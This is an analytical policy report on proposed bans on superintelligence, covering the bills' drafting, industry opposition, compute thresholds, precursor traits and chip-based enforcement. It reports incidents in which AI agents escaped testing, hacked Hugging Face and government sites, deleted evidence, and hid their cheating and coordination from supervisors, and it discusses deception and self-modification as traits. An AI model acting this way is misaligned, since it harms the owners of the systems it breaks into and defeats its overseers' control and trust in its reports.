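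British parliamentarians also appear more willing to back regulation than a ban. Before introducing his bill, Sobel counted more than 125 who supported ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Just over 70 signed the September letter in favour of his ban. ControlAI had longer to collect names for its call, so the gap may exaggerate the difference in support. Both groups are small minorities of a Parliament with more than 1,000 members.

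Sobel concedes that his bill may not produce an international agreement on its own. He says it will "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep", and it did at least make ministers explain their refusal. Supporters can also argue that predictions of failure are partly self-fulfilling, because legislators will never learn how many people want a ban if everyone who wants one asks for something else because they think it cannot pass.

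They also have a precedent for acting early. In a Lords debate in January, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer recalled the Warnock committee, which proposed in the 1980s that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days. Nobody could then keep an embryo alive that long in a laboratory, so the limit did not require anyone to give up existing work. A ban on superintelligence would not either, but the rules on precursors and automated research would restrict work in which companies have already invested heavily.

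### Is the drafting the problem?

The 14-day rule was also easy to apply because it only required counting days. Deciding whether an AI system is a superintelligence is much harder. Reason points out that the US bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, yet Casar referred to that bill when asked how his short version would work. A legislator could therefore support the aim of either measure and reasonably refuse to vote for its text.

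Supporters can answer that bad drafting is a reason to amend a bill, and that Congress often leaves technical boundaries to an agency, which would have expert advisers under the US bill. That answer is weaker for a criminal law, because developers need to know what is illegal before they risk prison.

Sanders and Casar included precursor traits because they want the law to take effect before anybody has built a superintelligence. If the ban covered only systems that had already outperformed humans in most domains, developers would know more clearly what was prohibited, but the government might have to wait for a dangerous system to exist before it could act.

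## Why do industry associations and technology think tanks oppose a ban?

The clearest opposition from this part of the industry has come from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. After the Sanders and Casar bill was announced in September 2026, ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" in a statement. He argued that more capable systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and cut families' costs, while "many of the most dire risks remain speculative". He wanted safety research to continue alongside development, and said the government and developers were already putting substantial resources into it. He also thought a ban would give China an advantage.

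Castro had opposed a ban before there was a bill. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), which summarizes his article for The Dispatch, dismisses calls for a ban as "speculation, not evidence" and recommends monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems instead.

### Who has taken a position, and who funds them

Most of the other well-known groups do not appear to have commented on the US bill, the British bill or the October 2025 statement. They include four American trade groups (the Computer & Communications Industry Association, NetChoice, TechNet and Chamber of Progress), the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and techUK, the British technology industry's association. Their positions on a ban cannot be inferred from their views on other AI laws. techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026),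 for example, is about getting British businesses to use AI. Some groups may have seen no need to respond to the US bill because, as Cappelletti noted, it was unlikely to pass.

The Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours rapid technological progress, has come closer to taking a position. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, its head of AI policy, Neil Chilson, attacked Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a proposal to "effectively outlaw promising AI progress". The book's proposal is broader than any of the three texts, so Chilson's opposition to it does not rule out his accepting a narrower ban.

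| Group | Main source of money | Position on a ban |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Companies and foundations; supporters have included Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Opposed |
| Abundance Institute | Donations | Against the book's broader halt; no known statement on the three texts |
| R Street Institute | Donations from foundations, companies and individuals | No known statement |
| CCIA | Member companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta | No known statement |
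| NetChoice | Member companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta | No known statement |
| TechNet | Member companies | No known statement |
| Chamber of Progress | Corporate partners, including Amazon and Google | No known statement |
| techUK | Member companies | No known statement |

Some of ITIF's backers would lose a great deal from a ban on superintelligence. That is a good reason to check ITIF's claims, but it does not make them wrong. The heads of several AI companies also take the danger more seriously than Castro does, so he is not simply repeating what those companies tell him.

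### How much would people lose?

Castro describes AI's benefits as "already tangible", but those benefits come from existing systems, which a ban on superintelligence alone would leave in place. The figures that CCIA (2026) published in March, in a statement about a different policy, also concern existing systems. Three in five American adults used generative AI less than three years after the first public release, which shows that people like today's tools but not how much a superintelligence would add.

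His argument is stronger against the rest of the US bill. The pause on advanced AI would delay the next generation of models, which might be better at designing drugs or writing software without being close to superintelligent. Critics also say the bill would outlaw some existing systems, in which case people would lose benefits they already have.

Supporters of a ban reply that people can get what they want from AI without superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the 2025 statement, said there was "simply no need to reach for the unknowable and highly risky goal", according to Hardin. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), by a Labour politician, similarly argues that a British law aimed at the most powerful systems could let "specialised and tool-like AI development thrive". Neither Fry nor the article shows that tools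 could do everything a superintelligence could, and it would be surprising if they could.

A ban would therefore do real harm, and whether it is justified depends on how much it reduces the risk of human extinction. If superintelligence would save 100,000 extra lives a year, a ban that delayed it by ten years would lead to a million deaths. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the ban would still save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. If superintelligence would instead prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, the same delay would lead to 300 million deaths, and the ban would have to reduce the risk by almost 4 percentage points.

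Opponents can fairly object that supporters could use this arithmetic to justify almost any ban by assuming a high enough probability of extinction. Castro's argument depends on there being little evidence for such probabilities.

### Are the risks still speculative?

In December 2025, ITIF described today's AI systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". That description has since become less convincing. In *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), Senator Sanders cites the OpenAI incident in July to answer the charge that the dangers of AI are science fiction. By his account, OpenAI gave its agents extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, tasks, and the agents hacked Hugging Face and then OpenAI itself. He says they also deleted evidence and that none of them alerted a human.

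Sanders is an advocate and says he is relying on what others told him, but OpenAI itself disclosed the escape and the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) adds that a second company, Modal, knew of attempts by the same rogue agent to compromise users of its platforms. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed new incidents in September in which agents under test had breached outside systems, including government websites.

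AI agents have already broken into computers that they had no permission to use. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all". They feared for digital infrastructure and the essential systems that depend on it. This fear requires much less speculation than the fear of extinction, because such break-ins have already happened.

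Castro's wording in September was more careful than ITIF's in December. He said that "many of the most dire risks" were speculative, which allows that some are not, though he did not say whether the July incident had changed his mind. His narrower claim is still defensible. The OpenAI agents seem to have been trying to do well on a test, and the damage was limited. A similar failure would end in extinction only if the systems were far more capable, pursued something incompatible with human survival and defeated everyone who tried to stop them, and no incident so far has shown all three.

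But an uncertain forecast can still have evidence behind it. The incidents support one part of the argument, that developers can fail to contain a system that pursues its task by forbidden means, but they are much weaker evidence about what goals a superintelligence would have. Waiting to see whether extinction happens would leave no chance to prevent it.

People inside the companies also take the worst outcome seriously. According to Common Dreams, Samuel Marks of Anthropic said developers think that what they are building could wipe out humanity or do comparable harm. Des Browne, writing for RUSI, says that the heads of the leading companies have acknowledged the risk many times but now "prefer to cloud the issue in the hope of avoiding regulation". But Altman and Amodei openly warned the UN Security Council about the risk in September. Their warnings are opinions, and insiders can be wrong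 about their own technology. Still, a fear that is common among the people who build the systems is hard to dismiss as uninformed.

This is awkward for trade associations that represent those people's employers, because an association that called the risk of extinction fanciful would contradict the heads of some frontier AI companies. Flynn (2026) told a Senate committee in June that one such association, the Information Technology Industry Council, had 80 member companies, including "leading frontier AI labs".

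Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes a different objection from outside the industry: "You can’t ban something that doesn’t exist." But Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, when nobody had cloned a human being. The article also points out that runaway machines are a familiar theme of science fiction. That may explain why the fear spreads easily, but it does not show that the fear is mistaken.

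R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes a more useful test from Adam Thierer, a senior fellow there. He would let experimentation proceed unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", and use targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. AI agents that hack into companies now look like such a threat. It is harder to say the same of a superintelligence that nobody has built, and Yampolskiy's warning that proof may come too late is a reason to doubt the test itself.

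### Would safety research and existing rules be enough?

Castro wants researchers to make AI safer while companies make it more capable. A good scientific reason for doing both at once, which Amodei gave in 2023 when he argued against a pause, is that researchers cannot study failures that models are too weak to show. This is a less persuasive reason to build stronger models now, because Amodei himself says today's models already show the relevant failures. But new failures may appear only in stronger models, and researchers cannot learn to prevent those without seeing them.

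Safety work also has to keep up with the development of more capable models. Lau and colleagues report that in September OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down, and paused training of its most capable models. A company that thought its safety work was keeping up would have had less reason to do that. Castro could accept such a pause if it gave researchers time to catch up, but his statement contains no rule for what should happen if they fall behind, which supporters of a ban want to decide in advance.

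Other industry groups argue that much of the necessary law already exists. CCIA (2025) told the White House that existing law could cover most aspects of AI. NetChoice argued more narrowly that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can already act against deceptive uses of AI through its power over unfair and deceptive business practices. Neither was discussing superintelligence. These laws work when a company lies about its chatbot, because the agency can investigate and penalise the company afterwards. They would do little about an irreversible harm, and they do not give officials a general power to inspect a model before a company trains it.

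The industry does support some new measures. CCIA (2026) backs the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would promote AI standards across government agencies and encourage companies to help write them. The audits and incident monitoring Castro proposes could reveal problems a company would prefer to keep quiet. But OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so officials would also need rules on how companies contain models during testing.

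Castro asked Congress to "continue strengthening" such work, but Congress had passed very little of it. Boudreaux (2026) reported in *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* that no federal framework for AI had left committee in either chamber by August 2026. In September, according to Lau and colleagues, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Castro's alternative was therefore still mostly a proposal, like the ban itself. It would be easier to pass, though, and someone who wants a ban could support it in the meantime.

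### One national rulebook

The trade associations have put much of their effort into a different issue, federal preemption, in which Congress would replace state AI laws with a single national standard. NetChoice has asked for a temporary pause on state regulation while Congress writes that standard. TechNet's *Get the Facts* calls for "carefully crafted preemption provisions". Chilson and a CCIA vice president signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), as did the head of Build American AI, the advocacy arm of an industry-funded campaign group. Thierer warned in his House testimony that American developers could be squeezed between European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of excessive state and local rules.

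Their practical complaint is that a company selling one model in fifty states could face fifty sets of audits and reporting deadlines, which would be hardest for small companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

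The campaign has had mixed results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), industry campaign groups did poorly in the November midterms while pro-safety groups did well, though AI did not seem to decide many races.

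The House bill closest to the industry's goal is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders bill, and addresses risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. TechNet welcomed the bill and said the country needed a federal framework for evaluating national security risks. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own obligations in those areas. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version in which federal law would set minimum requirements and more protective state laws would remain in force.

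A national rulebook is compatible with a ban, and the Sanders bill would itself create one. The associations' campaign still affects the prospects for a ban, because supporters of a ban could also try to pass one in the states. Lau and colleagues report that Florida is already seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A federal law that only set minimum standards could leave a state free to forbid superintelligence within its borders, but a broad enough preemption clause would reserve that decision for Congress.

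## Would the proposed bans outlaw AI systems that already exist?

If courts read the US bill literally, it would probably outlaw some systems that AI companies already run, because existing models seem to have several of its listed precursor characteristics, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill's definition of superintelligence is much less likely to cover any system in use today, and its compute threshold triggers only a pause on development. The British bill poses a smaller risk to existing systems.

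Del Schlangen makes the most developed case that the US bill is a de facto ban on today's frontier systems, meaning that it would forbid them in practice without naming them. In an opinion article for the libertarian magazine Reason on 19 November 2026, Schlangen argues that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill "would outlaw AI developed by frontier labs today".

Marcus shared a post in which Andrew Curran exaggerated by writing that the bill would pause all American AI development. Schlangen's claim, which is about the permanent ban, is harder to dismiss.

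### Which models are above the compute threshold?

The pause applies to systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, as Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports. Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from, usually a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is there because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

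A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is just under two thirds of the threshold, so a company could still build it during the pause. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would need 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold.

Both examples are close to real models that Meta released in 2024, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. Meta reported that training the larger one took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Anyone could download it, so copies of a model above the threshold have been on private computers for more than two years.

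A very large model can still fall below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, it beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks. A pause in force at the time would have stopped Meta from training the weaker model but allowed DeepSeek to train the stronger one, and this mismatch between compute and capability grows as training methods improve.

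Companies rarely publish their training compute, so counts of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP depend on outside estimates. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023. The count is certainly higher now and presumably includes all of the leading companies' current flagship models.

The threshold is also lower than the 10^26 used in two other American measures, California's SB 53 and Senator Josh Hawley's bill, S. 2938. A 400-billion-parameter model would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26, nearly three times as many as in the example above. Sanders and Casar could therefore exempt many existing models from the pause by raising their threshold tenfold, but the pause would still cover the most heavily trained ones.

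The pause would stop companies from developing more models of this size, but the sponsors' description does not require companies to switch off the ones they already have.

### Does the definition of superintelligence cover AGI?

The definition that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September covered AI that could "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range" of domains. It might well have applied to AGI, and perhaps to some systems already in use. According to Stan, the bill as introduced covers AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

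The sponsors changed the wording so that a system must beat humans, not just match them, and must do so on "most" tasks, a stricter requirement than "a broad range". Suppose a system equalled humans on 30 of 100 varied cognitive tasks, beat them on 15 and did worse on the rest. Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could have argued that 45 tasks were a broad range. Under the introduced wording, only the 15 would count, which is far from most.

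The change was especially important for OpenAI. According to the Resistbot petition, the company's president had declared by 10 September that the AGI era had begun. Under the September wording, that would have come close to admitting that OpenAI had built a banned system, whereas the introduced wording meant a company could say it had reached AGI without conceding that it had broken the law.

The new wording leaves a gap between AGI and superintelligence, but a developer might soon cross it with a routine update. AI systems are better at some tasks than others, so one that matched humans overall would probably beat them at some tasks and lose at others. If it won at 48 of the 100 tasks, a modest upgrade could take it past 50.

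The result also depends on which humans a court uses for comparison, since neither version of the US definition specifies them. Today's best models probably do better than an average adult at many written tasks, such as translating a contract or solving a calculus problem. They would do much worse against the best specialist in each field. A court that chose the average adult could conclude that some existing systems were already superintelligent.

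There is also no agreed list of cognitive tasks. A model that excelled at programming would gain one point if officials counted programming as one task, but it might gain dozens if they counted each programming language separately. Marcus calls the proposal "naive about the complexities in benchmarking" and worries that authoritarians could "play games with the rules". An official could punish a company by choosing tests that its model would pass, or protect it by choosing tests that the model would fail.

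Under the bill, a system also counts as superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The September summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example. "Undermining" could mean something as limited as an effective propaganda campaign, although a court would probably interpret it in light of the much larger harm it was meant to illustrate. No publicly known system can disempower humanity, and even Amodei's September warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet was a forecast.

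On the more natural reading, then, the bill's general definition of superintelligence does not cover existing systems. That is consistent with the objection in Persuasion that nobody can ban something that does not exist. Schlangen's complaint that the bill bans what companies already have fits the precursor rules rather than this definition, so the two objections do not contradict each other.

### Do existing systems have the precursor traits?

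The bill lists six precursor characteristics, and a system that displays even one of them would be illegal. Reason and Roll Call describe five:

- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
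- the capacity to modify its own functions

Since one trait is enough, the answer does not depend on the sixth.

The best evidence on AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing records and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

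If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Most people would call that a great acceleration. But the estimated doubling is uncertain. According to Lorica, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the confidence interval as roughly 1.3 to 3. At 1.1, the same calculation gives AI a contribution of only 8 per cent, which is too small to call a great acceleration.

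A prosecutor using this evidence would also have to show which model was responsible for the progress, because METR measured a whole company, with all its models, staff and equipment, whereas the bill applies to individual systems. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not represent AI research as a whole. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its team found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

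Schlangen acknowledges that people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, so he relies instead on the other verb, "automate", which needs no adverb. When they announced the bill, its sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, today's models already have the first trait on the sponsors' list.

His argument depends on what it means to automate a process. A washing machine automates laundry even though somebody still has to load it, and by that standard any model that writes code for AI researchers could qualify, including coding assistants several years old. On a stricter reading, a system automates AI research only if it can do the whole job without people. Mowshowitz, who is more alarmed than most by METR's findings, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a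 year away, which implies that it has not happened yet. Existing systems would therefore be allowed under the stricter reading but probably banned under the looser one.

The evidence is much clearer for hacking. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, so nobody has to infer the ability from a benchmark. The sponsors again attribute the trait to current models, which they say "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Any sensible reading of this trait would cover the models involved in the break-in.

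The same incident is evidence of deception. According to Axios, the models tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. But a literal reading of this trait would also cover far weaker systems. Pluribus, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook built in 2019, can only play poker, and it beat professional players partly by bluffing. Almost any language model can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one.

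For weapons, developers have taken precautions without proof that their models would help people make them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later, though it said it lacked definitive evidence. Newer models are more capable, so the concern has presumably grown. But how much "uplift" a model provides depends on whether it is compared with a library, a search engine or an older chatbot.

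Self-modification is the most ambiguous of the five. In 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps the versions that do better on tests. It raised its score on one set of software problems from 20 to 50 per cent, while its underlying language model stayed the same. The system therefore modified its own functions if "system" means the whole agent, but not if it means only the language model.

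For several of the traits, safeguards may not be enough to make a model legal. A model that knows how to design a pathogen but refuses to explain it still has the capacity, and users have often found ways around such refusals. If refusal is not enough, a developer would have to remove the knowledge itself, which is hard to do without also damaging the model's understanding of ordinary biology. Removing the capacity to deceive may be even harder, because a model that can tell a story or play a negotiator can also mislead people.

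METR's findings also show that a system could have a precursor trait without posing much danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic uses this threshold to decide when to take more care, whereas the US bill would use a similar trait to define a crime.

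### What would recklessness mean for developers?

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover recklessness. Recklessness requires knowing of the risk, so the rule might spare a developer whose model turned out to have a trait nobody anticipated, but it would offer little protection to frontier developers now. The sponsors have publicly said that current models can hack and automate research, and METR has published its estimate, so an engineer at a leading company could hardly claim never to have considered the possibility.

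If a company's safety team found that a model could deceive its users, the team's report would be evidence that the company knew about the risk. A company that had run no tests might be in a better legal position. Legislators could avoid this incentive not to test by making tests compulsory or by protecting developers who promptly report what they find.

Recklessness is also a problem because the traits are so broad. Most people accept a law against recklessly endangering others because they have a fair idea of what endangers people. Here, a developer would have to judge whether a court would consider a given improvement in research speed "great", and could face up to 20 years in prison for a careless misjudgment.

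Because the precursor ban also covers possession, it would apply to more than developers. Llama 3.1 405B can write a deceptive email, so on a literal reading, someone who downloaded it in 2024 would be breaking the law by keeping it. The sponsors can't have meant to criminalize everyone with a copy, but if a court adopted that reading, those people would have to rely on prosecutors not to charge them.

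### What can supporters reply?

The compute formula supports Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems. ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. Many specialised medical models need far fewer.

This is a good answer to Curran but not to Schlangen, whose objection is about the precursor ban. That ban covers any system showing a listed trait, even one well below 10^25 operations. Casar highlighted the precursor ban to reporters, according to Roll Call.

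Resistbot paraphrases a more relevant point from Roman Yampolskiy, that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. American drug law, for example, has covered chemicals "substantially similar" to banned drugs since 1986, and expert chemists give evidence about whether a new substance qualifies. Without that rule, chemists could make a trivial change to a banned molecule and sell it legally. AI developers could get around a ban in a similar way if it named only particular models or benchmark scores.

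But the drug law also shows why the required state of mind matters. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew either that the substance was controlled or what features made it so. Developers would not have the same protection under the US bill, which would allow convictions for recklessness. Expert interpretation works better in a licensing system than in a criminal trial, because a company can ask the regulator before it acts.

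Supporters can also argue that the precursor rules are meant to cover current systems. The sponsors cited the abilities of today's models as a reason to legislate, so it would be odd if their bill left those models untouched. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in its 3 September release, described the bill as a way to stop companies "from building machines humans cannot control". Someone who thinks OpenAI has already lost control of its agents could accept that the next version should be illegal, and perhaps the current one too.

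On this view, Schlangen has described the bill correctly but has not shown that it is a mistake. To do that, he would have to show that the lost benefits outweigh the reduction in risk. His argument is still a good objection to presenting the bill as a ban on hypothetical future machines, since voters who support such a ban may not want to lose the assistant they use at work.

The sponsors have not clearly said they want to withdraw existing products. Sanders told reporters it would be irresponsible to let companies "make these products even more advanced", and in his interview with Cappelletti he summed up his position as "slow it down". Both remarks suggest a halt at roughly the current level, whereas the precursor rules, read literally, would force companies to return to less advanced systems.

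The bill's structure also gives reason to doubt the literal reading. Sanders and Casar propose to pause advanced AI and then license it. If almost every advanced system were already illegal because it could deceive people or write code for AI researchers, the new department would have hardly anyone to license. American courts usually try to interpret a law so that each part has some effect. A judge might therefore rely on the words "could lead to" and require a precursor trait to be a real step towards superintelligence. This reading would exempt the poker program and probably the old copy of Llama, but perhaps not the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

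The sponsors' September summary suggests another way to reconcile the two parts. Under it, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks", so companies might be allowed to sell large models once they had removed the listed traits. This would save the licensing system, but it assumes that developers know how to remove those traits.

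Better drafting could resolve much of the dispute. Marcus recommends language from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which would let developers continue work on narrow tools and on systems "significantly below the current frontier" in software development, hacking and autonomy. They could build anything with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority that they could control it. Poker programs and chatbots a few generations old would clearly be legal.

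Aguirre's wording compares systems with one another, which avoids the question of what counts as human performance. But it would restrict companies from building another model as strong as today's best, because such a model would not be significantly below the frontier. Legislators would also have to decide whether "current" refers to the date of the law or of the project. If the frontier moved forward with each approved model, systems that needed approval one year could be exempt a few years later.

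### Would companies have to stop using the models they have?

The answer differs between the permanent ban and the pause, and between building a new model and running an old one.

| Part of the US bill | Building a new frontier model | Using an existing one |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Illegal if it outperforms humans in most domains or could disempower humanity | Probably no effect today |
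| Ban on precursor traits | Illegal if it displays any listed trait | Illegal on the same test, even inside the company |
| Pause at 10^25 operations | Illegal until the new department has rules in place | Apparently still legal |
| Charters after the pause | Needs a charter | Selling it needs a charter |

During the pause, a hospital could apparently keep using a large model to summarise patients' records if the model had no precursor trait, but the company behind it could not train a larger successor. After the pause, the company would need a charter to keep selling even the old model. If the department refused one, the company could no longer sell an existing product, but because of a regulator's decision about that company rather than an automatic ban.

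It is unclear whether the bans would cover updates to existing models. Developers often train a released model further to fix security flaws or stop it from giving dangerous advice. An update adds little compute, but a model already above 10^25 stays above it. SB 53 counts this later training towards its threshold. If the US pause did the same and treated updates as development, companies would have to leave known faults in models that millions of people were using. An exemption for safety fixes would solve this problem, though officials would need to check that companies were not using it to make their models more capable.

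A strict precursor ban would be far more disruptive than the pause, since it would cover use as well as development. A software company that relied on a frontier model would have to replace it with a weaker one or do the work by hand. Casar's later idea of a short bill against recursive self-improvement would avoid most of this disruption if it prohibited only the activity itself, because companies could keep using the same models for other work.

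The British bill already takes roughly that approach. Its definition of superintelligence requires that a system be able to defeat the state's authorities, and no known system could. The bill also bans a precursor outright, but that ban applies to an activity, automated AI research with little human direction. A company could therefore break the law by using a model for such research, while a hospital or a bank could legally use the same model for other work.

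Some current research might still be at risk in Britain. METR's estimate suggests that AI already does a substantial part of the work at one leading company, but METR did not set out to measure how closely people direct it. A laboratory in London could reduce its legal risk by having researchers choose the experiments and review the results. The laboratory would have a weaker defence if its researchers let agents run for weeks and read only the final report. Lorica raises the same uncertainty by asking what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

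### Do existing laws make a ban unnecessary?

Opponents could argue that a ban adds nothing useful if current laws already apply to frontier systems. ITIF comes close to this argument by recommending incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead of a prohibition. Legislators in Europe and California have passed roughly similar rules, with compute thresholds that cover many leading models. Hawley has proposed a stricter version for the whole United States.

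| Measure | Threshold | What developers above it must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect against theft | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information and report critical incidents | In force |
| Hawley's S. 2938 | 10^26 | Take part in a federal testing programme before deployment | Introduced only |
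| Sanders and Casar's bill | 10^25 | Stop development, then obtain a charter | Introduced only |

The EU AI Act uses the same threshold as the US bill, 10^25 operations, for a very different purpose. It presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission. The developer must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, including by having people attack it, and take steps to reduce the risks. A company can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not pose such a risk. Once it meets its duties, it can sell the model without first obtaining a licence.

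The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market, and it can impose fines. But it would first have to find a problem with that particular model, and by then the company could already have used the model in its own laboratories outside Europe.

SB 53 requires less. Developers above its threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All developers above the threshold must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. A company that breaks these rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 does not give California the power to refuse permission for a model.

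U.S. Senator Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) comes nearest to a prohibition. It would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers could not deploy a system trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in the program and supplied the information that officials requested. Deploying a system without meeting these conditions would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A company that cooperated could still deploy a system that performed badly in the tests, unless Congress passed a further law. Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee.

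All three measures use the threshold to decide who must provide information and take precautions. Because the threshold is crude, it will sometimes cover harmless models, but such errors do less harm here than when it decides who may build a model. If a harmless model is slightly above the threshold, its developer has some unnecessary paperwork under SB 53, while under the US bill the project would stop until the department was ready.

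The existing laws therefore weaken the argument that governments are doing nothing, and they could give officials much of the evidence needed to enforce a ban. They do not replace a ban, however, because a company could fully comply with both the EU AI Act and SB 53, report that it was close to building a superintelligence, and then legally build it, unless a regulator found grounds to intervene in time.

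## Could a ban be enforced and checked?

A government could probably detect a secret attempt on its own territory to train a model as large as today's biggest. Smaller projects would be harder to detect, and no test can yet show reliably that a system is not superintelligent. Most enforcement plans therefore regulate computer chips, which are expensive, countable, and made in very few factories.

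### What could an enforcer observe?

New chips are the easiest to track. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of eight proposals for international agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Three firms make the specialised memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these few companies could follow each chip to the data centre that installs it.

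Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Investigators could probably trace many of the other chips, but roughly a million might remain unaccounted for.

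Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site a tenth as large has coolers that look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. In one test, a computer program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

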